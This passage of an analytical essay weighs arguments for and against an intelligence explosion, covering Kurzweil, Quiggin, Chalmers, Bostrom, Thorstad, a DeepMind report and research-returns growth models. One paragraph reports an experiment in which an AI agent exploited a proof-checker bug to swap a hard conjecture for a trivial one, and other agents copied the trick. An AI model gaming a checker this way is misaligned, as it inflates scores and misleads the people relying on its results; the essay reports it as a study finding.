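That alone would not make a singularity less likely. Hanson extrapolated from the earlier jumps and suggested that in the next mode the economy might double in days or weeks, but two or three jumps are a very small sample for such a forecast. The views differ most in what they predict if no new cause of growth appears. Hyperbolic growth would keep accelerating, whereas in Hanson's history growth would stay at the industrial rate until a new cause started another mode.

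### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his case on technology rather than population. Under his law of accelerating returns, each advance supplies better tools for making the next, so the pace of change keeps rising. In a 2001 essay he forecast that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The figure follows if the rate doubles every decade. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the original rate add up to 20,460 years.

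His broadest evidence is a set of charts of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer. They plot how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, with gaps of hundreds of millions of years at one end and a few decades at the other.

Critics suspect that the line reflects the way people choose milestones. Recent history is full of events that seem important, while a compiler may cover a billion years of early life in an entry or two. The gaps between milestones therefore shrink towards the date of the chart. A scholar in 1800 could have drawn a similar line that converged on 1800. Kurzweil replied by combining fifteen lists from different sources and showing that they broadly agree. This doesn't remove the problem, because all the compilers were looking back from about the same time.

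The physicist Theodore Modis, who assembled the data from those lists, argues that the pace of change follows an S-curve and that Kurzweil has mistaken the first half for an exponential. Around 2020, Modis observed that the exponential trend implied about five milestones in the previous twenty years, each comparable to the transistor or the internet, and he counted none. Large language models came into wide use soon afterwards, and Kurzweil's supporters would surely count them. Whether they rank with the transistor is again up to the compiler, so a list of milestones can't settle the argument.

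The record of computing is much firmer, because people can measure calculations per second per dollar. Kurzweil tracks this quantity through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He accepts that each technology follows its own S-curve, but he argues that another takes over when one approaches its limit, and that the combined curve has kept rising for a century.

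Kurzweil also claims that the growth is double-exponential, which the Fourmilab website's review of his book describes as the exponent itself growing exponentially. In his model, computing power is proportional to knowledge, W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. This alone gives ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds spending on computing, N, which also grows exponentially, so that dW/dt = cNW, where c is a constant. If N grows as e^(gt), then W grows as e raised to the power (c/g)e^(gt).

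Ord shows that growth of this kind has no vertical asymptote, which fits Kurzweil's view that growth will stay finite. A reader commenting on John Quiggin's *Singularity draft review* (2005) reported hearing Kurzweil say in a radio interview that the trend "doesn't become infinite but it does become vast".

In a debate about S-curves in the same comments, Tyler Emerson defended Kurzweil, arguing that a trend that had survived five technologies and a hundred years deserved the benefit of the doubt. The other reader answered that many things last for centuries and then stop, so anyone who admits that the trend must end needs a reason to think it won't end soon. Emerson then cited Seth Lloyd's calculation that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. This is a better argument than the length of the trend because it gives a reason to think there is room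 for more growth. But engineering and cost may impose much lower limits than physics does.

### From computing power to economic growth

Quiggin, an Australian economist, took the trend in computing seriously and asked how it would affect the rest of the economy. He thought technical progress outside computing and the internet had become very slow. The average American spent more time travelling by car to shops and work than a generation earlier. Advocates of the singularity reply that slow cars will not matter once people can upload their minds or assemble goods from atoms, but this assumes the breakthroughs in question.

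Quiggin argues that the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price of computing halves and people buy more than twice as much, computing takes a growing share of the economy and pulls overall growth towards the pace of Moore's law. Something like this happened in communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent around 1990, as digital methods took over. If people buy less than twice as much, computing becomes almost free and contributes less and less to growth. The economy keeps growing at its usual 3 per cent or so only if the elasticity is very close to one.

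Quiggin saw a reason why the elasticity might stay close to one. In weather forecasting, each equal step in accuracy takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the step before, and many other problems may be similar. He guessed that the elasticity was slightly above one. He still regarded the singularity as science fiction, but he did not rule out a period of unprecedented growth and thought that even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

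When he reposted the piece as *Singularity review repost* (2012), a reader, JW Mason, objected to the estimate. If statisticians count one new machine as two old ones because it is twice as fast, constant spending looks like half the price and double the quantity, so the measured elasticity is one by construction. Mason reported that the official quantity of computers in the United States rose by 133 per cent between 2001 and 2011, while their value in dollars rose by only 3 per cent. That decade looks like the case in which computing becomes almost free. The later boom in spending on AI computing suggests the opposite, although spending on data centres does not measure how much the rest of the economy gains from them.

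In October, Quiggin (2026) republished the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* as a contribution to the current debate about AI and growth, adding the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The joke suits the forecasts of Good's generation better than 2026, when AI already outperforms the best people at some intellectual work. His argument about demand does not depend on the joke, since even very capable machines change overall growth only to the extent that the economy finds uses for them.

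### What a trend can show on its own

The long record undermines the assumption that growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year is normal. In Kremer's figures, population growth was below 0.001 per cent a year for most of the last 200,000 years and reached 2 per cent in the 1960s. Anyone who had projected either rate indefinitely would have been badly wrong. Another large change is therefore quite possible, but it could be a slowdown.

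Evidence from trends also tends to arrive late. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish steady exponential growth from growth heading for an explosion. Using illustrative growth parameters, with improvements of 10 per cent each and a 5 per cent chance of error, they get about 29. By then capability has risen about sixteenfold and roughly two-thirds of the expected time to the explosion has passed. Real observers would need longer, because the calculation assumes they see every improvement as it happens.

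Knowing what causes a trend can help people see earlier that it may end. The total population alone gave little reason to doubt the doomsday equation until the mid-1990s, but birth rates were already falling in the 1970s. Anyone who knew that the acceleration depended on extra output becoming extra people could have doubted the equation then.

For hyperbolic growth to return, something other than larger families would have to turn extra output into extra inventors. AI is the obvious candidate, since a company that can afford more chips can run more copies of the same software. Whether this will happen depends on how much of an inventor's work AI can do and how quickly new ideas become harder to find, so it cannot be determined from graphs of world population or chip prices.

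## Is the argument for an intelligence explosion sound?

The core of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is that if AI can do an inventor's work, it could invent better AI. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

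Good's argument skips a step, because a machine could be better than people at design and still be unable to improve on itself. Chalmers fills this gap by arguing that a machine that surpasses people at design can build something more intelligent than anything people can build. Since people built the machine, its best design must be more intelligent than it is, and the same reasoning then applies to its successor. How large each improvement would be remains an open question. Good also compared his machine with individuals, whereas large teams with powerful tools build modern AI. A machine that outperforms any individual researcher may have to run as thousands of copies before it can outdo the organisation that made it.

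Chalmers's full argument uses his scale of AI (at least average human level), AI+ (above the best human) and AI++ (superintelligence):

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The argument concludes that there will be superintelligence. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is more cautious than most forecasts. Every premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. The premises entail the conclusion, so critics have to reject one of them or expect a defeater.

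### Reaching the human level and passing it

Chalmers gives two arguments that people can build human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so a computer that simulates it closely enough should behave as intelligently. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

Some philosophers deny that any computer program could match human thought. Chalmers replies that if the brain relies on some physical process other than computation, engineers could in principle build machines that use it. Others hold that a simulated brain would not really understand anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside because he measures intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that acts like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

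Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a subtler weakness in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would find that it had evolved there, so we can learn little about how hard it is to evolve from the fact that it happened here. The separate evolution of clever animals such as octopuses is better evidence. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers accepted that such doubts reduce the evolutionary argument to a supporting role and relied mainly on brain simulation.

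Engineers have since trained neural networks on data instead of taking either route. Chalmers had listed this method among the possibilities, though in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. His critic Igor Aleksander objected that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could build a better one. Modern AI contradicts this, since its makers only partly understand how it works.

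*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, says that AI has not yet reached that level. It defines human-level AI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and lists learning on the job and robust planning among the weaknesses of present systems. Thorstad, the main recent critic of the argument, grants for the sake of discussion that machines may get near the human level.

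The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't produce geniuses. Brain simulation isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers also thinks evolution is unlikely to have stopped at the highest achievable level of intelligence.

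Today's AI systems learn largely from human writing, so they may be confined to human concepts, a doubt that Chalmers did not discuss. Genewein and colleagues call this the "abstraction barrier" and imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's, all of it limited to the science known before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity. A system limited in this way could still be superhuman at using existing concepts, as OpenAI's agents were when they solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in 2026. That result is strong evidence that AI can surpass the best human mathematicians, but weaker evidence that it can invent a new branch of physics.

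### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is the most important for an explosion. Suppose people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are by a certain ratio. If increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, the machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, and so on. Chalmers calls this assumption the *proportionality thesis*.

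The thesis has to hold only until AI reaches superintelligence. If that means, say, a hundred times human intelligence, and each generation gains 10 per cent, the thesis has to hold for 49 generations. But small departures from it matter a great deal.

| Gain in each generation | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent every time | A hundredfold increase after 49 generations |
| 10 per cent, then 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on (10 divided by the number of the generation) | No ceiling, but a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations |
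| 10 per cent, then 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, halving each time | Never more than about 21 per cent above the starting point |

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains, like the one in the last row, converges to a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument assumes a minimum gain in every generation, which rules out such a series. His answer is logically correct, but critics can still doubt that real machines would achieve the minimum.

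Chalmers offers little evidence that they would. His main example is Alan Turing. Chalmers assumes that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet could invent a computer when the average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it doesn't show what would happen in the fiftieth round of improvement. He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and Turing's machines could not design anything.

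Both replies succeed against the example. Chalmers himself wrote in 2012 that he had no knockdown argument and that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the thesis. He added that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the thesis.

A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks showed how much the proportionality thesis matters by applying the argument to teachers instead of machines. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. AI differs from teaching on the second point,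 because its designers can change the system that learns as well as what it is taught. The proportionality thesis is the claim that AI also differs on the first.

Chalmers also has a fallback argument in case intelligence stops rising. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. This would be far beyond any human, even if each of its thoughts were one that a human could have. This extreme example requires running hundreds of minds about 160 million times as fast as human ones, but a thousandfold speed-up would still compress the thinking part of those five years of work into less than two days.

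### Bostrom's fraction

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the same issue as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Suppose machines do the designing, so optimisation power is proportional to their intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence rises at a rate proportional to I, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², which is hyperbolic growth.

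Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. After the first simulation of a brain, programmers could quickly simplify it or simulate other brains. An AI could absorb the entire Library of Congress, or run on more and faster hardware. One clever insight might supply the last missing piece of software, or an AI's general reasoning might become good enough for it to take over the work of improving itself. Thorstad finds the ideas about brain simulation, reading and hardware plausible but too modest to produce an explosion. He thinks the other two merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

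The suggestion about reading has held up better than Thorstad's reply implies, since training on huge amounts of text has made language models much more capable. But Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade.

Bostrom also argues from history that if computing capacity doubled every 18 months while people put constant effort into it, recalcitrance must have fallen as 1/I. Thorstad answers that doubling capacity is not the same as doubling intelligence, and that the effort was far from constant. Economists have calculated that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

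The figure of 18 is a weaker objection to Bostrom than it seems, because it measures effort per doubling, whereas recalcitrance is effort per unit added. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, so it rose roughly three-million-fold over the same period. Researchers in 2014 therefore put in 18 times the effort but added about three million times as many transistors a year, and the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. If transistors were units of intelligence, and design effort grew in step with them, Bostrom's formula would still give runaway growth. Thorstad's reply therefore depends on his other point, that a chip with a million times as many transistors is not a million times as intelligent.

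### Do harder ideas cancel out better researchers?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and those left are deeper and warier. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critique of long-range AI forecasts, cites an estimate that overall research productivity halves about every 13 years.

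Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could increase the number of researchers much faster than ideas get harder to find. The semiconductor industry took more than forty years to increase its research effort 18-fold, and training a human researcher takes years. A company with AI researchers could increase their number by the same factor within hours by diverting chips from other work. Without diverting any, it could do so in little more than a year if effective computing power (hardware and better algorithms combined) grows about tenfold a year, as the report estimates. If spending did not rise, it would take about two years.

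This is a good answer to anyone who infers a slowdown from falling productivity alone. It doesn't show that AI would outpace the growing difficulty of research, because ideas get harder to find as more research is done, however quickly it is done. If AI researchers did a century's work in a year, the remaining ideas would become a century's worth harder in that year. As Thorstad says, the difficulty belongs to the problem and remains when a different kind of researcher works on it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a mathematical model of AI research, likewise treats diminishing returns as the obstacle that an explosion has to overcome. Whether an explosion would overcome them is a quantitative question.

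### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Some parts of the improvement loop may be hard to speed up. Suppose nine-tenths of the time it takes to develop a better AI goes on work that machines can speed up. Even if that work becomes instantaneous, the remaining tenth takes as long as before, so the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Thorstad mentions mining, building factories and generating power as possible slow parts. *Making AI Inevitable* adds that bottlenecks can spread, because an industry that innovates slowly holds back every other industry that needs its products.

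The slow part may shrink, however. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the share of tasks that only people can do falls as technology improves, and the slower of this decline and the growth in effective computing power limits how fast research can speed up. Some processes would still be slow for physical reasons. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIs doing research would have to wait for chemical reactions, for factories, and even for the results of large computer experiments, no matter how fast they could think.

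Even a process that runs ten times as fast would fit ten years of progress into one. That could satisfy the weak version of the hypothesis in *Rebooting the singularity*. Davidson and his co-author consider that version nearly as worrying for safety as the strong one, and much easier to defend.

Thorstad's argument from physical limits is also about how far growth can go. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much power goes through them, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. He accepts that engineers may find ways around some of these limits but expects growth to slow while they look.

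Chalmers replies that human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical maximum. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on a tiny fraction of a data centre's power. Better algorithms also don't require smaller transistors. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three a year. None of this shows how to build such efficient machines, but it does mean that the end of Moore's law would not by itself end progress in AI.

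### What does extra computing power buy?

Thorstad's final objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that performance in each field improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. If linear gains in intelligence need exponential growth in computing, computing would have to grow faster than exponentially to produce exponential gains in intelligence.

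The objection depends on how people measure performance. Chess and Go ratings, for example, use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should outscore that opponent by about ten to one, and a player rated 800 points above by about a hundred to one. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in that ratio. Chalmers concedes more generally that if intelligence explodes on one measure, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it does not.

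Thorstad invites his opponents to produce a measure that shows consistent exponential growth. One candidate comes from the evaluation group METR, which has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, grows exponentially. But nobody has shown that a system that can do a ten-hour task is ten times as good at designing AI as one that can do a one-hour task.

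Computing power can also be used to run more copies of an AI instead of a better one. In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a critic doubted that copies would help much, because human researchers bring different ideas and training, whereas copies of an AI are identical. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who wrote the paper with Davidson, asked the critic to imagine a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher at a leading lab. A company that hires more people has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates, but each new Ava is as good as the first, and the copies can retrain and specialise. The critic accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots. Neither had data on how the output of AI researchers grows with their number, and the answer may differ between tasks that divide easily and tasks that need a single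 good idea.

### If intelligence is not one scale

So far the argument has treated intelligence as a single quantity. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much it has practiced. By that definition, a machine that becomes an outstanding chip designer by training on enormous amounts of data has not necessarily become more intelligent. The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected in 2016 that being intelligent at a task is different from being able to improve one's own intelligence at it. A system could therefore become more intelligent without becoming better at building its successor.

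Chalmers had already reformulated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version assumes that there is an ability, G, and that machines with more G are proportionately better at building machines with still more. It also assumes that people can build a machine with more G than they have, and that G correlates with some other ability, H, that people care about. Skill in programming is a plausible G, and H might be the ability to do science or to win a war. If these assumptions hold, both G and H grow explosively.

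This version answers Chollet, because the chip designer's growing skill can drive the loop whatever that skill is called. It answers Walsh only in part, because although G by definition helps to produce more of itself, Walsh can still ask whether any real ability does so at a constant rate. The proportionality thesis still has the same gap.

The reformulation also shows that an explosion in programming ability might bring no comparable explosion in other abilities, a problem the single scale hid. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, as distinct from structural obstacles, such as diminishing returns, and defeaters, which he calls manifestation obstacles. He thinks it is manageable because a brilliant programmer that is bad at biology might still be able to build a system that is good at it. That is plausible where feedback is fast and reliable, as in software, but less plausible where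 learning requires years of experiments on living things.

Genewein and colleagues keep a single scale, the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. Mathematically, a higher score is always possible below a theoretical maximum that no real computer can reach. But nobody can compute the score exactly, and two systems with the same score can be good at very different things, so the score is of little use for predicting what a particular AI could do.

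### Hard problems and the limits of computation

Another possible limit comes from computer science. Some problems become so much harder as they grow that even vast computing power barely helps. The standard example is 3-SAT, which involves setting n variables to true or false to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Computer scientists long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve the worst cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with n. If that were true, each doubling of computing power would add only a fixed number of variables to the largest problem anyone could be sure of solving.

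The exponential time hypothesis is false. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a proof that the proof checker Lean verified, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and one of its models found the core algorithm. Genewein and colleagues count these results among recent AI feats that may become cheap and routine within a decade.

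3-SAT may still be hard, because P versus NP remains open. This is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, where "quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. Suppose that computing power doubles every year. If the solving time is exponential in n, the size of the largest solvable problem grows linearly with the number of years. If the time is, for example, 2^√n, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but slower than an exponential, the size grows with the square of the number of years. The size grows exponentially only if the time is a fixed power of n. So if P and NP are different, exponential growth in computing power will not bring exponential growth in the size of the worst cases of 3-SAT that computers can solve, even with the new algorithms.

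Computational hardness would threaten an intelligence explosion only if designing better AI required exact solutions to the worst cases, and nobody has shown that it does. Genewein and colleagues compare AI design with chess. Perfect play would require a search far too large for any computer, but chess programs that use good approximations beat every human. For the same reason, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was never clearly an obstacle to an intelligence explosion, even before it was refuted.

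The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued more broadly that AI can never lead to superintelligence, because an ordinary computer can never create a machine that solves problems no algorithm can solve. Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't require such a machine. The intelligence of a mouse, an ape and Einstein may all be within the limits of ordinary computation, and there is no reason to think Einstein was close to those limits.

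### Google DeepMind's account

Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for superintelligence than Chalmers does. Their system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They think AI might advance from human level to superintelligence in four ways, only one of which is recursive self-improvement. The others are more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, and large groups of AI systems working together.

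The route through large groups of AIs does not require any single AI to become more intelligent than a person. The report estimates that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these make a little over elevenfold, which the report rounds down to ten. At that rate, after ten years a company could run ten billion times as many copies of today's AI, which is more than one for every person on Earth even if it starts with only one. But this assumes that spending rises almost 10,000-fold, which an economy of anything like today's size could not afford. If spending did not grow at all, the cost of a given task would still fall about a millionfold.

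The report also identifies a bottleneck that Chalmers and Thorstad do not discuss. A system that improves itself needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and human experts can't easily grade work better than their own. Automatic grading is faster, but AI systems learn to exploit its faults. In an experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but had no power to stop it. A self-improvement loop that rewards such tricks would raise scores without producing better AI. Formal mathematics is relatively easy to check, so the problem is probably worse in fields where a correct answer is harder to recognise.

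People might also lack the motivation to create a singularity, or deliberately prevent one, which Chalmers considered the most likely reason for it not to happen. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government would try to prevent one, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then get there first. Genewein and colleagues similarly write that accidents or a public backlash could lead governments to slow AI down, but that economic and military rivalry discourages this.

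The report is cautious overall. It considers a plateau near the human level unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems, but says that recursive self-improvement could explode, fizzle out or do anything in between, and that forecasters have no historical precedent to fit a model to. It was written by employees of a company that is trying to build such systems, yet it says only that nobody can rule out continued acceleration.

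### What the argument leaves to measurement

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence was rising anyway, with average IQ scores going up by about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that this would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people more intelligent than today's best, but not as far beyond them as they are beyond a mouse. Much of the argument's interest therefore depends on speed. Without numbers, Chalmers makes a reasonable case that human intelligence is not the maximum and that machines can help to build better machines, but he does not establish that this would happen quickly or continue for 49 generations.

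Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim deserves little confidence without extraordinary evidence. That is a fair objection to the claim that machines will become thousands of times as intelligent as people within months, but a much weaker objection to the claim that progress will be unusually fast for a few years. Even a small probability could justify some preparation. Chalmers suggested that a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would be enough reason for at least a hundred people to think hard about it.

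Only the third premise requires a precise rate. One would have to know, for the same step, how much more research a better AI can do and how much more research the next improvement takes. If the research an AI can do increases by 10 per cent at each step and the research needed increases by 5 per cent, each step takes less time than the last. If the figures are reversed, each step takes longer, even though every machine is still better than the one that designed it.

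## Under what conditions would growth run away?

In Solomonoff's 1985 "infinity point" model, better AI can do more research and the next improvement never gets harder. Suppose AI takes over the work behind Moore's law, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on the new chips, so they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in half a year. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

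Real research gets harder as it advances. If each doubling of speed needed twice as much work as the last, AI researchers who were twice as fast would only keep pace, and every doubling would take two years.

### Research labour against harder ideas

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how researchers produce ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

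Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Ord explains that Jones set λ at 1 or below because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β (beta) determines how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they improve it by the same absolute amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

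Now replace the people with AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given set of chips can do, and let C be the computing power available. The amount of AI labour is then L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Better software now appears in the equation twice, because it enlarges the workforce (λ) and leaves harder problems to solve (−β). Suppose A has just doubled from 1 to 2. Progress per month is now 2^(1 + λ − β) times what it was, but the next doubling, from 2 to 4, must cover twice the distance. It therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^(1 + λ − β), or 2^(β − λ), times as long as the last one.

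If λ is larger than β, this factor is below 1. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the total time for all the doublings is finite, as in Solomonoff's model, which is the special case λ = 1 and β = 0. If λ equals β, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the one before, but growth never stops.

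Economists usually express the threshold using a ratio called the returns to research, r = λ/β. Growth runs away if r is above 1. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

The derivation assumes that AI does all the research and that C stays constant. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same threshold under the same assumptions. Progress can still be fast when r is below 1 if companies keep buying chips. With r at 0.9 and computing power growing at a constant rate, the equation implies that software efficiency would eventually grow at nine times that rate, though the growth would still be exponential.

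### A worked example

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses central estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make r about 1.39. The workforce then has to grow by about 65 per cent each time software efficiency doubles to keep the next doubling from taking longer. But doubling software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. At r = 0.9, the workforce would have to grow by 116 per cent, so doubling it would not be enough.

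Li and colleagues use the first pair of values and a starting growth rate that would double capability every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. Capability in the model then becomes infinite after 16.65 months. The table compares this result with steady growth from the same starting rate, and with a case where r = 0.9 and β is unchanged. Figures are multiples of the starting capability.

| Month | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.9 |
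|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 26 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 380 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 4,100 | 12 | 9.0 |
| 16.65 | Infinite | 13 | 9.8 |

Li and colleagues stress that these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. After six months the three columns are still close together, and measurements of AI progress are too rough to detect the difference.

Even the date depends on what "a doubling time of 4.5 months" means. Because growth speeds up from the beginning, the first doubling in the table takes only 3.9 months. If it took 4.5 months, the model would reach infinity after 19 months instead. Chan and colleagues regard the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, so they add up the doubling times only until progress is ten times as fast as at the start, which takes nine doublings, or about a year and a half.

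The λ value of 1.40 is somewhat doubtful because it is well above Jones's limit of 1 and implies that doubling the workforce would multiply progress by 2.6. That could be reasonable if more efficient AI researchers also have better ideas, but adding more copies of the same researcher is unlikely to have that effect. If λ fell to 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just below 1 and growth would not run away. If λ fell to 1 but r stayed at 1.39, so that β fell to 0.72, growth would still run away, but it would take about 23 months. In this model, r therefore determines whether growth runs away, while the timing depends on the difference between λ and β.

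A related objection is that the basic model assumes enough weak researchers can always do the work of one great one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's own model separates efficiency, the research output of a given amount of computing on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Raising efficiency is like adding more students, while producing a researcher like Radford requires raising capability.

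Ord similarly calls the basic model a "labour explosion" instead of an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. This reasoning holds if they can choose between the two kinds of improvement, but not if the hardest research tasks are beyond them, because the basic model assumes that AI has already automated everything.

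### Growth in steps

In Jones's equation with AI labour, all growth faster than exponential ends in a finite-time singularity. This is not true of every equation, as Sandberg's example with a logarithm already showed. In a simpler case from Ord, AI improves at 10 per cent a month, then 20, then 30, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points. Capability grows faster than exponentially but is still finite at every date, so an observer who concluded from the first three figures that growth was hyperbolic would be wrong.

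Growth like that in Sandberg's example could also arise in practice. If each AI researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, A, then total progress is proportional to A × log A, which gives the double-exponential growth that Kurzweil describes. Ord admits that a small amount of duplicated work or extra difficulty would push growth out of this narrow range.

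His more important argument is that Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as though every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next, whereas real feedback happens in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. In AI development, one step can take months or years. Ord calls the length of a step the *generation time*, by analogy with the time between one infection and the next in an epidemic.

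Suppose the generation time is fixed, and each AI's capability exceeds its predecessor's by the square of the predecessor's capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. The continuous version of this rule is the standard equation for hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity at a finite time. The stepped version never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of steps fit before any date and each one adds a finite amount.

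Ord's theorem says exactly when growth in steps has a finite-time singularity. Two conditions must both hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many steps fit into a finite period.
- The gains in capability add up to infinity.

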